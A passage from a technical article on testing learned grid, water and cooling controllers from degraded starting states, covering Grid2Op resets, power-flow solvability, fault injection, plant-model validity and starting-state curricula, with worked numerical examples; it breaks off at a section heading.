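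One remedy is to write the correct count into the simulator after the reset. The tester then has to rebuild the first observation, because the one returned by the reset still shows zero. Since version 1.11.0, the tester also has to set a second counter, which tracks time above the protection threshold. That threshold can differ from the line's limit. A safer remedy is to start the run two steps earlier, with the fault already present, and let the count build up, which also updates every other timer.

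### Solving the equations at the start

A tester can't choose the current in each line separately from everything else. In a steady-state grid model, the tester supplies the demand, the generation and the connections, and a solver finds voltages that balance the power at every node. For node $i$ the balance is

$$P_i=\sum_j V_iV_j\left(G_{ij}\cos\theta_{ij}+B_{ij}\sin\theta_{ij}\right),$$

where $P_i$ is the net power entering the grid at that node, $V_i$ and $V_j$ are voltages, and $\theta_{ij}$ is the difference in phase angle between nodes $i$ and $j$. The constants $G_{ij}$ and $B_{ij}$ describe the electrical connections. A second set of equations covers reactive power, which supports voltage. Line loadings follow from the solution, so a tester who wants a line at 120% of its rating has to adjust demand, generation or connections until the solver returns that figure.

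Similarly, in a hydraulic model, the tester sets tank levels, pump status and demand, and the solver finds flows and pressures that balance at every junction.

Sometimes the solver finds no answer. In an invented example, two parallel 110 kV lines supply a town, and each has a reactance of 60 ohms. If the lines have no resistance and the town draws no reactive power, the most they can deliver is

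$$P_{\max}=\frac{V^2}{2X},$$

where $V$ is the supply voltage and $X$ is the combined reactance. With both lines in service, $X$ is 30 ohms and the maximum is about 202 MW. With one line out, $X$ is 60 ohms and the maximum falls to about 101 MW. If the town draws 120 MW, no set of voltages satisfies the equations after the outage. On the real grid, the voltage would collapse or protection would cut off customers.

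If the town draws 95 MW, there are two solutions with one line, at about 90 kV and about 63 kV in the town. This close to the maximum, an iterative solver that starts from normal voltages can fail to converge or converge to the wrong solution. Failure to converge may therefore mean that the state can't exist, or only that the solver didn't find it. A converged state isn't necessarily acceptable either, because 90 kV on a 110 kV network is already an emergency. In a water model, a converged solution with negative pressures usually means that the network could not deliver the assumed demand.

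To tell the two kinds of failure apart, the tester can lower demand until the solver finds a solution, then raise demand in small steps, using each solution as the first guess for the next. If the solver keeps failing at the same demand level even with smaller steps, there is probably no solution above that level.

Grid2Op raises an error when the first power flow of a reset fails. A script that catches the error and draws another starting state will drop some of the most severe outages from the sample without any record. The script should log these failed starts separately.

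The first solution can also change the state that the tester asked for. According to the documentation, the simulator disconnects any line that starts the episode far enough above its limit to trigger immediate protection, and the controller can reconnect it straight away. Ecosyste.ms lists a fix in version 1.11.0 for cascades that could begin at the first observation, so the behaviour may depend on the version. In any version, the tester can detect the problem by comparing the lines out in the first observation with those in the request.

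### Initial values in dynamic models

A dynamic model also tracks how stored quantities change over time. Many such models have the form

$$\dot x=f(x,y),\qquad 0=g(x,y).$$

Here $x$ holds quantities that can't change instantly, such as tank levels, water temperatures and generator rotor speeds, and $y$ holds those that adjust almost at once, such as voltages and pressures. The tester may choose $x$, but must then solve $g(x,y)=0$ for $y$. If the tester adds a pipe burst but keeps the pressures from before it, the starting state doesn't satisfy this equation.

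The values within $x$ also have to be consistent with each other. In the earlier cooling loop, which holds 20 m³ of water, a chiller failure on a hot day leaves a cooling shortfall of 250 kW. If the tester sets the water to 16 °C but leaves 30 tonnes of steel pipes and heat exchangers at their normal 10 °C, the steel absorbs about 88 MJ as it warms to 16 °C. That is as much heat as the shortfall adds in six minutes, and the real plant would not provide this extra cooling. The error produces no warning because each temperature is plausible by itself.

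A simple way to check the starting state is to compare the first simulated change with a hand calculation. If the plant is meant to be in a steady state, the stored quantities should barely change. If it is in the middle of an emergency, they should change at the rate the fault implies. With one pump broken, the water level in the tank from the earlier examples should fall by 25 cm an hour. If the level holds steady in the simulator, something is wrong with the starting state.

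### Setting the state or injecting the fault

A tester can produce a degraded start either by setting the variables directly or by beginning from normal operation, injecting a fault and letting the model run until the controller takes over.

Direct setting is cheap, since it takes little more than one solution of the equations per start, and it can produce any combination, however rare. But it can also produce states that the plant could never reach. Suppose the tank normally stays between 2.5 and 4 m, and a tester specifies a level of 0.5 m ten minutes after a pump fails. The lowest level possible after time $t$ is

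$$h(t)=h_{\text{low}}-\frac{q_{\max}\,t}{A},$$

where $h_{\text{low}}$ is the lowest normal level, $q_{\max}$ is the largest net outflow and $A$ is the floor area. Even with both pumps stopped, a town drawing 300 m³ an hour lowers a 400 m² tank by only 12.5 cm in ten minutes. The level can't be below about 2.4 m. Reaching 0.5 m would take at least two hours and forty minutes with both pumps stopped, or eight hours with one running. A state that passes this test may still be unreachable for some other reason, but a state that fails it needs a different history, such as a burst pipe.

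Protections also restrict which starting states are possible. In the AI4RealNet challenge, for example, no starting state should have a line in service at more than twice its limit. Training on states that the protections rule out wastes effort, and a failure from one is no evidence of how the controller would perform on the real plant.

Fault injection avoids most of these errors because the model itself produces the degraded state. Timers advance, protection systems act and tanks drain at the right speed. The resulting state is still only known to be reachable in the model, and errors in the model's equations carry over to it.

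Running the simulator before each start takes more computing time, though not always much more. Ecosyste.ms lists speeds for the simulator on a laptop with a fast solver and no controller actions. On a 118-node grid, version 1.12.1 ran 1,220 steps a second and version 1.11.0 ran 250. Simulating an hour before each of 10,000 starts takes 120,000 steps, which is less than two minutes with the newer version and eight minutes with the older one. Simulating a full day before each start takes 39 minutes or about three hours. Resets add to these times, and a detailed dynamic model could be far slower.

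The larger drawback of fault injection is bias, because it rarely produces deep shortages or unusual combinations unless the tester selects for them. The resulting states also depend on what controls the plant between the fault and the moment the learned controller takes over. To produce a P6 start, for example, the tester has to run an operator's rule or an optimiser between the two outages.

### How long to let the model run

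The settling period, the time between the fault and the controller's takeover, determines which emergencies the controller sees. Under the three-step rule, an overload that begins with the fault either clears or disconnects the line within four steps. If the tester always waits half an hour before handing over, no starting state will contain one of these overloads, so the sample leaves out the cases where fast switching could have saved the line. It may still include later overloads caused by the disconnection.

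A long settling period also filters out the worst faults. If 50 of 1,000 injected faults black out the grid within ten minutes and the controller takes over after fifteen, none of those 50 becomes a starting state, and the measured failure rate is too low. The tester should report the 50 blackouts alongside the results.

Without a settling period, the controller faces every fault from the moment it occurs, with all the reserves intact. That suits a controller that is already running when the fault occurs, but not one that an operator switches on an hour later. It therefore makes sense to draw the settling period at random from the range of delays expected in service, and to record it with each start. That range might be five minutes to an hour for a grid and several hours for a tank.

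The two methods work well together. A tester can set the slow variables directly, such as tank levels and temperatures, run the plant briefly in normal operation so that everything else adjusts, then inject the fault and run the model until the takeover. This produces low tank levels without simulating the whole day that led to them. The normal run has to be long enough for mismatched values, such as the temperature of the cold steel, to even out. After that run, the tester should check that the slow variables are still at their intended values.

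At the takeover, the tester can make a full copy of the simulator for each controller. Grid2Op's copying function carries over the overload counters, switching delays, generator timers and battery charge. The documentation advises against copying without a reason, but giving several controllers an identical start is a good reason.

### A checklist for each starting state

1. Record the simulator version, the random seed, the demand record, the start step and every option passed to the reset. Restore any line ratings changed for an earlier episode.
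2. Compare the first observation with the request. Look for extra lines out, missing outages and changes that came from the demand record.
3. Read back every counter, timer and stored quantity. Give each one a deliberate value, or write down why the default is right.
4. Try to reconnect the failed equipment with the first action. The attempt should fail unless the real equipment would be available.
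5. Confirm that the equations solved. If they did not, approach the state from a lower demand, and log the start if it still fails.
6. Check the solution against physical limits and protection settings. Look for negative pressures, very low voltages and lines in service above their immediate trip level.
7. Calculate by hand how fast one stored quantity should change, and compare it with the first simulated step.
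8. Write down a history that leads to the state: the normal condition before the fault, the fault, the time since then and any operator actions. If no history fits, label the state as not shown to be reachable and keep it out of the main failure rate.
9. Save the state, restore it and repeat a run with the same actions and disturbances. The two runs should match.
10. Confirm that the episode has not already ended when the controller takes over. Otherwise an automatic search for failing starts will collect states that had failed before the controller could act.

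## Whether the plant model still holds in a degraded state

A complete, consistent and reachable starting state can still give a misleading test, because the plant model may wrongly predict what happens next. Engineers mostly fit and check these models on ordinary operation, so a simplification that causes little error in normal conditions can cause large errors once a line is out or a water main has burst.

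The resulting errors are of two kinds. In a false pass, the controller keeps the simulated plant within its limits but would fail on the real one. In a false alarm, it fails in simulation but would cope in reality. False alarms waste training effort and can cause a good controller to be rejected. False passes are more dangerous, and training makes them more common because policies learn to exploit simulator errors.

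### Steady states in place of transients

The usual grid simulators for reinforcement learning compute a series of steady states five minutes apart, on the assumption that the grid moves from one to the next without incident. Dai, Preece and Panteli (2022), in *Benefits and Challenges of Dynamic Modelling of Cascading Failures in Power Systems*, argue that this assumption is becoming less reliable as wind and solar power replace heavy rotating generators.

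Just after a grid loses an amount of generation $\Delta P$, its frequency changes at about

$$\frac{df}{dt}=-\frac{f_0\,\Delta P}{2HS},$$

where $f_0$ is the normal frequency and $S$ is the total rating of the generators. The inertia constant $H$ is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the rotating machines could supply their full output. In an invented example, part of a 50 Hz grid has been cut off from the rest with 1,000 MVA of generators and an $H$ of 4 seconds. If it loses 100 MW, the frequency falls by 0.625 Hz a second. Unless the generators respond first, it reaches 49 Hz, where European grids start to disconnect customers automatically, in 1.6 seconds. With half the inertia, it takes 0.8 seconds. A steady-state model with enough spare generation in the area reports no problem, which is a false pass.

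Overloads can also spread between two steps. In *Dynamic Modeling of Cascading Failure in Power Systems*, Song, Cotilla-Sanchez and colleagues (2014) used a dynamic model called COSMIC to simulate the loss of two lines on a 39-node test grid. Nothing else disconnected for almost 52 seconds. Within the next second, relays disconnected six more lines and some of the demand at two nodes, and the grid broke into three parts. A controller that acts every five minutes would not have acted in that time, and a simulator with five-minute steps cannot represent the sequence.

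Steady-state models can also overstate how far line outages spread. Dai and colleagues simulated 1,000 double outages on a synthetic 200-node grid, using both a dynamic and a steady-state model. The steady-state model understated small losses of demand because it left out the frequency swings that trigger automatic disconnection of customers. But it produced longer chains of line outages because it disconnected every overloaded line at once. The dynamic model disconnected the worst first, which often relieved the others. The steady-state model also used the linear approximation described below, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of modelling changes over time. Neither this study nor Song's involved a learned controller, and both started from an intact grid and applied the outages during the run.

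A tester can check the plant model by rerunning a sample of starts in a dynamic simulator. Dai and colleagues needed 14.8 hours on a desktop computer for their 1,000 cases, or 53 seconds each, which is too slow for training but fast enough to check a few hundred starts. The simulator's time step also needs checking, which a tester can do by shortening it until the results stop changing. Dai and colleagues' estimate of the average demand lost stayed at about 47.4 MW for steps of up to 0.1 seconds, then fell to 39.5 MW at 0.3 seconds because the longer steps missed some automatic disconnections.

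### The linear approximation and low voltage

Some fast simulators replace the full AC power-flow equations with the "DC" approximation, which still describes an AC grid despite its name. It assumes that every voltage is normal, that phase angles differ little between neighbouring nodes, and that resistance and reactive power don't matter. The flow between nodes $i$ and $j$ is then

$$P_{ij}=\frac{V^2}{X_{ij}}(\theta_i-\theta_j),$$

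where $V$ is the normal voltage and $X_{ij}$ the reactance of the line.

The DC approximation's equations always have a solution on a connected grid, even when the real grid cannot deliver the power demanded. In the earlier example, a town draws 120 MW but its one remaining 110 kV line can deliver at most 101 MW. The DC approximation puts all 120 MW on that line, and the test continues.

The DC approximation is also misleading when the full equations have a solution. When the town draws 95 MW through one line, the town's voltage falls to about 90 kV. The line then carries about 610 amps, but the approximation assumes 110 kV and gives 499. If the line is rated at 550 amps, the approximation puts the load at 91% of the rating when it is really 111%. Both this error and the previous one let a state pass the test when it should fail. The remedy is to solve the full equations for every state the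 controller visits in the test and flag any voltage outside its normal range.

According to its documentation, Grid2Op itself contains no assumptions about the grid's physics. A separate component, the backend, computes the flows, and it may in principle be steady-state or dynamic, AC or DC. Readers therefore cannot tell which equations were used in a Grid2Op test unless the tester names the backend.

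Even the full AC equations need an assumption about how demand changes with voltage. The calculation above fixes the town's demand at 120 MW whatever the voltage. If all the demand came from simple heaters, which draw less power as the voltage drops, the equations would have a solution at about 94.5 kV, with the town receiving 89 MW, and the solver's failure would be a false alarm. Real demand is a mixture of load types, and transformers that restore customers' voltage over the next few minutes push demand back up.

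Song and colleagues ran the same 1,200 double outages on a 2,383-node model of the Polish grid under three assumptions about how demand responds to voltage. The average loss was 644 MW when demand fell with the square of the voltage, 848 MW when it stayed constant, and 889 MW when it fell very slightly with voltage. A test that includes low-voltage starts should use at least two demand models.

### Relays that act too simply

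Grid2Op represents overload protection with a counter, and studies set it differently. In *HUGO* (2024), a study of switching controllers, a line disconnects after three consecutive steps above its limit. In RL2Grid, it does so after more than two. Many real relays act sooner on larger overloads. Song and colleagues include a relay that follows the temperature of the line:

$$\frac{dT}{dt}=rF^2-kT.$$

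$T$ is the temperature above the surrounding air, $F$ is the current, and $r$ and $k$ set how fast the line heats and cools. The table compares this kind of relay with the three-step rule from the AI4RealNet challenge. The figures are for a line that was at its full rating before the fault, with $1/k$ equal to ten minutes and a relay that acts at the temperature a steady 110% of the rating would eventually produce.

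| Current after the fault | Three-step rule disconnects after | Temperature relay disconnects after |
|---|---|---|
| 105% of rating | 15 minutes | Never |
| 120% | 15 minutes | 6.5 minutes |
| 190% | 15 minutes | 50 seconds |

The counter gives a false alarm for the slight overload and a false pass for the severe one. The temperature relay's trip time also depends on the line's earlier load. If the line had been running at 60% before the fault, a current of 120% would take about fifteen and a half minutes to trip the relay. A reset therefore has to set line temperature along with the other hidden variables.

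A counter also leaves out other kinds of relay. COSMIC models five, including distance relays, which use the voltage and current at one end of a line to detect a nearby fault. A heavily loaded line at low voltage can produce similar readings without a fault. On a nine-node grid, Song and colleagues disconnected one line, and half a second later a distance relay disconnected another and split the grid. A low-voltage relay then cut a quarter of the demand at one node, which raised the voltage at a neighbouring node before that node's own relay had to act. A simulator would have missed the split and given a false pass if it left out distance relays, or missed the voltage recovery and given a false alarm if it left out low-voltage relays.

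Relays can also have defects that nobody notices until a disturbance makes them act wrongly. *The Risk of Hidden Failures to the United States Electrical Grid* (2021) warns that one common calculation, which finds the smallest cut in demand that restores a workable grid, always returns an answer but misses the cascades that such defects cause. Even relays that act as intended can black out a large part of the network, according to *Simulating the stochastic dynamics and cascade failure of power networks* (2018).

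A tester can check the protection model by comparing the simulated relays with the utility's settings, then repeating some tests with one relay near the fault failing to act or acting wrongly. The simulator's code needs to be checked too. Ecosyste.ms lists a bug, fixed in Grid2Op version 1.11.0, that multiplied the threshold for immediate disconnection by the threshold for slow overloads. If a developer had set these at 2 and 1.1 times the line's limit, lines would have disconnected immediately only above 2.2 times the limit. A simple test is to push one line just past each threshold and note when it disconnects.

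### Islands and lost customers

An island is a part of the grid that has lost its connection to the rest. It may keep running at its own frequency if it has generators that can match its demand; otherwise its customers lose power. Simulators for training controllers have usually not modelled which of these happens. In *HUGO* the episode ends if the grid splits, if any load or generator loses its connection, or if the solver finds no solution. Marchesini and colleagues also end an episode when the grid splits or cannot meet total demand.

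When an episode starts from a degraded state, this rule mostly produces false alarms. A split that blacks out one village ends the episode just as a national blackout does. The rule is stricter than the planning standards, which allow operators to disconnect customers after some double outages. It also hides differences between controllers, because the episode ends even if the controller would have restored the village's power in ten minutes.

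Zhao, Chen and Jin (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning for Resilient Power Grids*, wrote that most grid simulators could not represent large blackouts or a network split into separate parts (islands). They modified Grid2Op so that episodes could continue in these conditions. Their study is one of the few that varied the starting state directly. An artificial event cut several lines of a 14-substation grid, and the controller then ran the damaged grid for 100 steps. They measured unserved demand, the number of islands and the time to recovery.

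The controller improved during training, but its actions after a test fault showed that it had not settled on an optimal policy. The result shows that a controller can learn something from such starts. It is not evidence that the simulated islands behaved realistically, because the check the paper describes was that the modified simulator matched the original when the new setting was off.

Since version 1.11.0, Grid2Op can continue an episode after a controller disconnects a load or generator, according to Ecosyste.ms. The release notes call this detachment, and the option is off by default. With it on, a controller can cut some demand to keep the rest of the grid running, and a tester can score the result by the share of demand served.

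The 2022 complaint is therefore out of date on lost customers, but it may still hold for split networks. The release notes describe disconnecting loads and generators, not running two live islands at different frequencies. COSMIC can run such islands because it divides its equations when the grid splits and simulates each part separately. A tester who needs islands in Grid2Op should build a small grid with generation and demand on both sides, cut the link and see whether both sides keep running. Disconnecting a generator and checking its timers is also worthwhile, because version 1.12.1 fixed how they update after a disconnection.

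Results also depend on how the tester counts cases where the solver fails. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) omits three of its 1,000 scenarios because the solver failed for reasons unrelated to the controller. Song and colleagues counted solver failures as total blackouts. In one of their sets of 1,200 double outages, 1,081 caused no further events, 88 caused further events, and the solver did not converge for the other 31. If any further event counts as a failure, the failure rate is 9.9% when the unsolved cases are counted as failures and 7.5% when they are left out.

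### Realism in the RL2Grid benchmark

RL2Grid is a useful case because people from the French operator RTE, Britain's National Grid ESO and the German operator 50Hertz helped write the paper. Marchesini and colleagues call the benchmark a first step and say controllers for real use will need more realistic environments. The table gives four of the differences they name. The last column is an inference about degraded starts and does not come from their paper.

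| In the benchmark | On a real grid | Likely error from a degraded start |
|---|---|---|
| Any element can move to either busbar | Some connections don't exist, and substations limit how many elements can connect | False pass, if the controller relies on a switch that isn't there |
| An overloaded line disconnects if nobody relieves it | Operators try to prevent overheating at all costs | False alarm, if operators would have stepped in at some expense |
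| A random process chooses the next line to fail | The grid must survive the loss of any single component | False pass, if the worst next loss never comes up |
| The largest grid has 118 substations | A transmission grid can have hundreds to thousands of nodes | Unknown |

They also point out that the demand and generation records are synthetic, that the benchmark simplifies the transformers that steer power between lines, and that it is unclear how much control operators have over batteries. The benchmark also doesn't distinguish maintenance that needs people on site from work that allows remote intervention. *Graph Reinforcement Learning for Power Grids* (2024), a survey, adds that Grid2Op's reliance on standard test grids may limit how far results apply to real grids.

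Most of the points on the RL2Grid list concern everyday operation. The list does not include transients or the behaviour of islands, which matter more as the starting state gets worse. A benchmark that fixed everything on the list could therefore still be unreliable for a grid with three lines out.

### Water demand at low pressure

Demand-driven analysis assumes that customers receive all the water they want, whatever the pressure. The solver then calculates the pressures needed to deliver it. This works in a healthy network, where the pressure is high enough for taps to run normally. After a burst or pump failure, the model can still show full demand being met at zero or negative pressure.

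Pressure-driven analysis reduces delivery as the pressure drops. The usual formula for a node with full demand $D$ and pressure $p$ is

$$q=\begin{cases}0 & p\le p_{\min}\\[2pt] D\left(\dfrac{p-p_{\min}}{p_{\text{req}}-p_{\min}}\right)^{1/2} & p_{\min}<p<p_{\text{req}}\\[6pt] D & p\ge p_{\text{req}}\end{cases}$$

Here $q$ is the flow delivered, $p_{\min}$ is the pressure below which nothing comes out, and $p_{\text{req}}$ is the pressure needed for full delivery. Water engineers often measure pressure in metres, as the height of a column of water.

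In an example network, two identical mains supply a district that has a demand of 50 litres a second and lies 30 m below the water level in its reservoir. Friction in a main carrying $q$ litres a second reduces the pressure by $0.016q^2$ metres. The pressure limits are $p_{\min} = 0$ and $p_{\text{req}} = 20$ m. With both mains open, each carries 25 litres a second and loses 10 m, so the district has 20 m of pressure and receives its full demand.

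Now one main closes. Demand-driven analysis sends all 50 litres a second through the other, which would lose 40 m, and reports a pressure of −10 m. In pressure-driven analysis, the flow and pressure have to satisfy two equations together:

$$p=30-0.016q^2,\qquad q=50\sqrt{p/20}.$$

Squaring the second equation gives $q^2=125p$. Substituting this into the first gives $p=30-2p$, so the pressure is 10 m and the district receives 35.4 litres a second, or 71% of its demand.

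The demand-driven model can make the controller look better or worse than it is, depending on what the test measures. If the test measures water delivered, the controller gets a perfect score even though nearly a third of the demand goes unmet. If it measures pressure, the modelled −10 m suggests a severe failure when the district really has weak but usable pressure. The model also draws water from the reservoir 41% too fast, so it can wrongly predict that a tank will run dry.

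EPANET has offered both demand-driven and pressure-driven analysis since version 2.2, with demand-driven as the default. A tester can look for episodes in which nodes fall below the required pressure and rerun them with the pressure-driven method. The pressure-driven formula is still an approximation. It does not include customers who fill tanks and buckets when supply returns, and leaks need their own relation between flow and pressure.

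### Pressure surges and air in pipes

EPANET also computes a series of steady states, so it leaves out pressure surges. When the flow in a pipe stops suddenly, the pressure rises by about

$$\Delta h=\frac{a\,\Delta v}{g},$$

where $\Delta v$ is the change in speed, $g$ is gravitational acceleration and $a$ is the speed of a pressure wave, often around 1,000 m/s in a metal main. Stopping water that moves at 1 m/s adds about 100 m of pressure, which can burst an old pipe. "Suddenly" means within the time a wave takes to travel along the pipe and back, which is four seconds for a 2 km main.

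Degraded starting states make surges more likely because pumps trip, valves close to isolate bursts and the controller then restarts equipment. If the simulation leaves out surges, a controller that slams a valve shut can pass the test by isolating the burst quickly, even though this might cause a second burst on the real network. Before relying on the result, the tester can replay the controller's fastest valve and pump changes in a surge simulator. If that is impractical, limiting how fast the controller can make these changes removes the worst cases.

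Low pressure can also let air into the pipes through valves, leaks or the outlet of a nearly empty tank. In a real network, trapped air can block the flow, and crews may have to refill the pipes slowly and release the air. The steady-state model makes recovery look too easy because it assumes that every pipe is full, so supply returns as soon as the pump restarts. A tester should flag any episode in which pressure falls below zero or a tank's water level nears the outlet, and should not count a quick recovery after that point as a pass without further evidence.

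### Heat transfer outside the fitted range

Models of cooling loops often use formulas that engineers have fitted to a particular kind of flow. At normal speeds, water in a tube is turbulent and mixes well, which helps it to absorb heat from the wall. At low speeds it moves in smooth layers and absorbs heat poorly. The Reynolds number separates the two:

$$Re=\frac{vd}{\nu},$$

where $v$ is the speed of the water, $d$ is the tube's diameter and $\nu$ is the water's viscosity divided by its density. Below about 2,300 the flow is normally smooth, and above about 10,000 it is fully turbulent.

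Water at 20 °C moving at 1.5 m/s through a 20 mm tube has a Reynolds number of about 30,000, so the flow is turbulent. A standard formula for turbulent flow is $Nu=0.023\,Re^{0.8}Pr^{0.4}$, where the Nusselt number $Nu$ measures heat transfer from the wall to the water and the Prandtl number $Pr$ is a property of the water, about 7 here. If the main pump fails and a small backup pump supplies 5% of the normal flow, the Reynolds number falls to 1,500 and the flow becomes smooth, or laminar. The turbulent formula then gives a $Nu$ of about 17, but the correct value is nearer 4 in a very long tube and 6 or 7 in a 3 m one. A plant model that still uses the turbulent formula therefore overstates heat transfer roughly three to five times, and the controller may pass a test in which the real equipment would overheat.

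The model can also err in the other direction. When the pumps stop, warm water may rise and keep the loop circulating slowly, which provides some cooling. A model that sets the flow to zero leaves out this cooling and can give a false alarm.

Phase changes are even harder to model. When water starts to boil on a hot surface, the bubbles at first carry heat away better than liquid alone. With more heat, steam covers the surface and heat transfer drops sharply. A liquid-only model therefore underestimates heat transfer at first and greatly overestimates it later, which is why models of reactor cooling have separate equations for steam and water. Slow-moving water can also freeze inside a chiller and split its tubes.

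The check is simple if the developer has kept the data used to fit the formula. At every step of a test, the simulator can record the Reynolds number, temperature and pressure and mark any value outside the range of those data. The data don't support a prediction made from a marked value, though the prediction may still be right.

### Equipment and people after the fault

In simulation, a controller usually receives every measurement and can operate every device that the fault did not explicitly remove. A real fault can take these away too. A flooded pumping station may lose its pumps, level sensor and communications together, and a substation without power may be able to operate its breakers only until its batteries run down. If the model leaves the flooded station's level sensor working, the test gives a false pass. For each fault, the tester should list which measurements and controls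 share a power supply, communications or location with the failed equipment, and remove those as well.

Simulators can also block actions that would work in reality. *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025) describes this problem with a common form of Grid2Op action, which sets the busbar of every element at a substation at once. If a line there is out of service, the simulator rejects the whole action because it includes that line. Every action of this form therefore fails at the substations at both ends of the line, which may be where the controller needs to act. The problem rarely arises from nominal starts, so tests from degraded states could make a controller look brittle when only the format of its actions is wrong. Leaving the disconnected line out of the action solves the problem.

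Automatic repairs cause the opposite error. In *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025), lines that disconnect because of excess current return to service automatically after ten steps. This is reasonable for an undamaged line, but if the starting state represents a fallen conductor, the same rule would put the line back in service after fifty minutes, assuming five-minute steps.

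Operators and other control systems also respond to the fault. An operator might lower a power station's output before a line overheats, and a pump's own pressure switch might stop it whatever the learned controller commands. Leaving operators' help out of the plant model tends to cause false alarms, where the controller fails a test but would have coped in the real plant, while leaving out local controls tends to cause false passes. Control-room staff can describe what they would do in the first half hour of each kind of fault, and the tester can then run the same starting states with and without those responses.

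### Validation against recorded disturbances

The most direct way to check the model is to replay a real event. The tester sets the model to the recorded condition before a fault, applies the recorded fault and operator actions, and compares the simulated flows, pressures or temperatures with the measurements. Using the recorded actions avoids mistaking wrong guesses about what operators would do for errors in the physics. A good match is evidence that the model works for that event and others like it.

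Severe events are rare, however. Dai and colleagues note that complete records of blackouts are scarce, partly because of confidentiality. They also say it is an open question whether tuning a simulator to reproduce one blackout makes it better at predicting others. Data on milder degraded states are much easier to find. Most line outages in Dobson and colleagues' data were planned, so utilities should already have many measurements of grids with a line out. A water company can collect its own data by closing a main at night and logging the pressures.

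Because single blackouts are hard to reproduce, researchers often compare a model with historical data on statistics such as how often large blackouts occur. A match is weaker evidence than it may seem, because models that disagree on other results can match the same statistic. In both of Dai and colleagues' models, outages spread faster as a cascade progressed, as they do in historical data, but the two models disagreed about how much demand was lost.

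Song and colleagues likewise found a realistic spread of blackout sizes. But when they modelled demand that varied with the square of the voltage, 2.5% of their cases lost all 24,602 MW. Those cases account for about 615 MW of the 644 MW average loss. They say that solver failures contributed greatly to the large blackouts, so part of the apparent realism comes from counting cases the solver couldn't solve as large blackouts.

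A more formal method starts from the measurements. Schulte, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2026), in *To Learn or Not to Learn*, use it to judge whether a control problem is worth reinforcement learning at all. They find ranges for the starting states, inputs and disturbances such that the model could have produced every measured trajectory. They then examine the error at each step:

$$r_k=y_k-\hat y_k,$$

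where $y_k$ is the measurement and $\hat y_k$ is the model's prediction without disturbances. If the error depends on the plant's state or the controller's action, the model may be missing something that a better one could capture. For example, a pump model might be accurate at normal pressure but consistently too high at low pressure.

Schulte and colleagues also compare a controller that uses the model with one that knows the disturbances in advance, over randomly drawn starting states and disturbances. A small difference in control cost means that the uncertainty hardly affects control. This helps decide which model errors to fix first. Their method was not designed for damaged plants, though. If all the measurements come from normal operation, a good fit doesn't show whether the model holds after a burst. A poor model can also fit the data if the range of disturbances is wide enough.

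### Comparison with a more detailed simulator

Comparing a simple plant model with a detailed simulator shows how far the two differ, even in states for which no measurements exist, but it cannot reveal errors that both share. Song and colleagues checked the simulator COSMIC against the commercial program PowerWorld on a nine-node grid and found an average difference within 0.11%. They had to set several time constants to zero or close to it to get this agreement, because the two programs modelled some generator controls differently. The check shows that COSMIC correctly solves equations similar to PowerWorld's, but it does not test whether those equations describe a real grid.

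They also compared COSMIC with a steady-state DC model on 336 pairs of line outages that earlier work had found to cause large blackouts. For each pair, they divided the number of lines that failed in both models by the number that failed in either:

$$R=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|A_i\cap B_i|}{|A_i\cup B_i|}.$$

$A_i$ and $B_i$ are the sets of lines that failed after outage pair $i$ in the two models, and $R$ would be 1 if the two sets always matched. $R$ averaged 0.19 over whole cascades and 0.35 over the first ten line outages. The DC model predicted 27 further line outages on average and 3,040 MW of lost demand, whereas COSMIC predicted fewer than eight outages and 23,873 MW of lost demand.

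Song and colleagues conclude that the models largely agree early in a cascade. "Largely" seems too strong for an average of 0.35, although some of the early sequences matched completely. The decline in agreement suggests that a simple model is more credible for a controller that stops a cascade in its first few steps than for one that rescues the grid after twenty outages.

It is better to run a learned controller in the detailed simulator than to replay its old actions, because once the two simulations diverge, the controller would see different measurements and might act differently. The sample should include starting states that the controller passed narrowly, where a small model error could change the result, and some that it passed easily, where a false pass would be most surprising.

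### Randomising uncertain parameters

Some model parameters are uncertain, such as the roughness of old pipes, the capacity of a worn pump or the way demand responds to voltage. The tester can run the model many times from each starting state, drawing these parameters from plausible ranges each time. A controller that survives a given start in only 60% of the runs depends heavily on values that nobody knows precisely. The tester should draw related parameters together, because pipes of the same age tend to be similarly rough.

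Randomisation cannot correct an equation of the wrong form. Suppose that, in the district with one main closed, the pressure needed for full delivery could be anywhere from 15 to 25 m. Pressure-driven analysis then gives a delivery of 34 to 37 litres a second. Demand-driven analysis gives 50 litres a second for every value in the range, because that pressure does not appear in its equations. A thousand random draws would therefore all give the same wrong answer, making it look reliable.

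The tester therefore has to vary the form of the model as well, by running the same starts with both kinds of water analysis, with several demand models for the grid, or with and without a given relay. If the controller passes under one plausible model and fails under another, the tester should count the start as unresolved, rather than as a pass or a failure, until a measurement or a better simulator shows which model is right.

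## Training with a curriculum of starting states

Once a developer has a set of degraded starting states and a plant model that is valid for them, they still have to decide before training how often to start from each state and whether to change those frequencies as training proceeds. A curriculum is a rule for changing them.

### What the starting-state distribution changes

If the controller observes the full state, a single policy can be the best one from every starting state, because what happens next depends only on the present state and the action. For example, the best response to a low tank and a broken pump is the same however often that situation appears in training. As long as training covers the states that matter, the distribution of starting states affects how quickly training finds the best policy, and whether it finds it at all, but not which policy is best.

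Tavakoli, Levdik and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Restart Distributions*, explain why neural networks complicate this. If a policy were a table with a separate entry for each state, extra practice in one state could not harm another. A network shares its parameters among all states, so an update that improves the response to a double outage can worsen the response to an ordinary morning. In simplified form, a network that estimates returns minimises

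$$L(w)=\sum_s d(s)\,\big(V_\pi(s)-\hat V_w(s)\big)^2,$$

where $d(s)$ is the share of training steps spent in state $s$ and $\hat V_w(s)$ is the network's estimate of the expected return $V_\pi(s)$. More visits to damaged states reduce the errors there. If the network is too small to fit everything, the errors elsewhere grow. Tavakoli and colleagues expect large networks to make this a minor problem in many tasks, though they offer no guarantee.

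Missing measurements are more serious because they change which policy is best. Suppose a controller takes over a nearly empty tank and no sensor shows whether the second pump works. The controller can wait, or it can open an emergency connection to a neighbouring network for a penalty of 10. If the pump is broken and the controller waits, the tank runs dry, for a penalty of 100. Opening the connection is worthwhile only if the chance of a broken pump is above 10%.

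Suppose the pump is broken in 1% of these takeovers in service but in 30% of the training starts. The controller learns to open the connection every time, which carries a penalty of 10, when waiting would carry an average penalty of 1. A larger network can't correct this, because its observations are the same whether or not the pump is broken. The developer can add a flow reading or a short history to the observations, or weight each training episode by how common its starting state is in service. Tavakoli and colleagues use no such weights. They argue that new starting states do not distort the simulator's transitions, but this justifies leaving out the weights only if the controller observes everything that matters.

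### The mismatch coefficient

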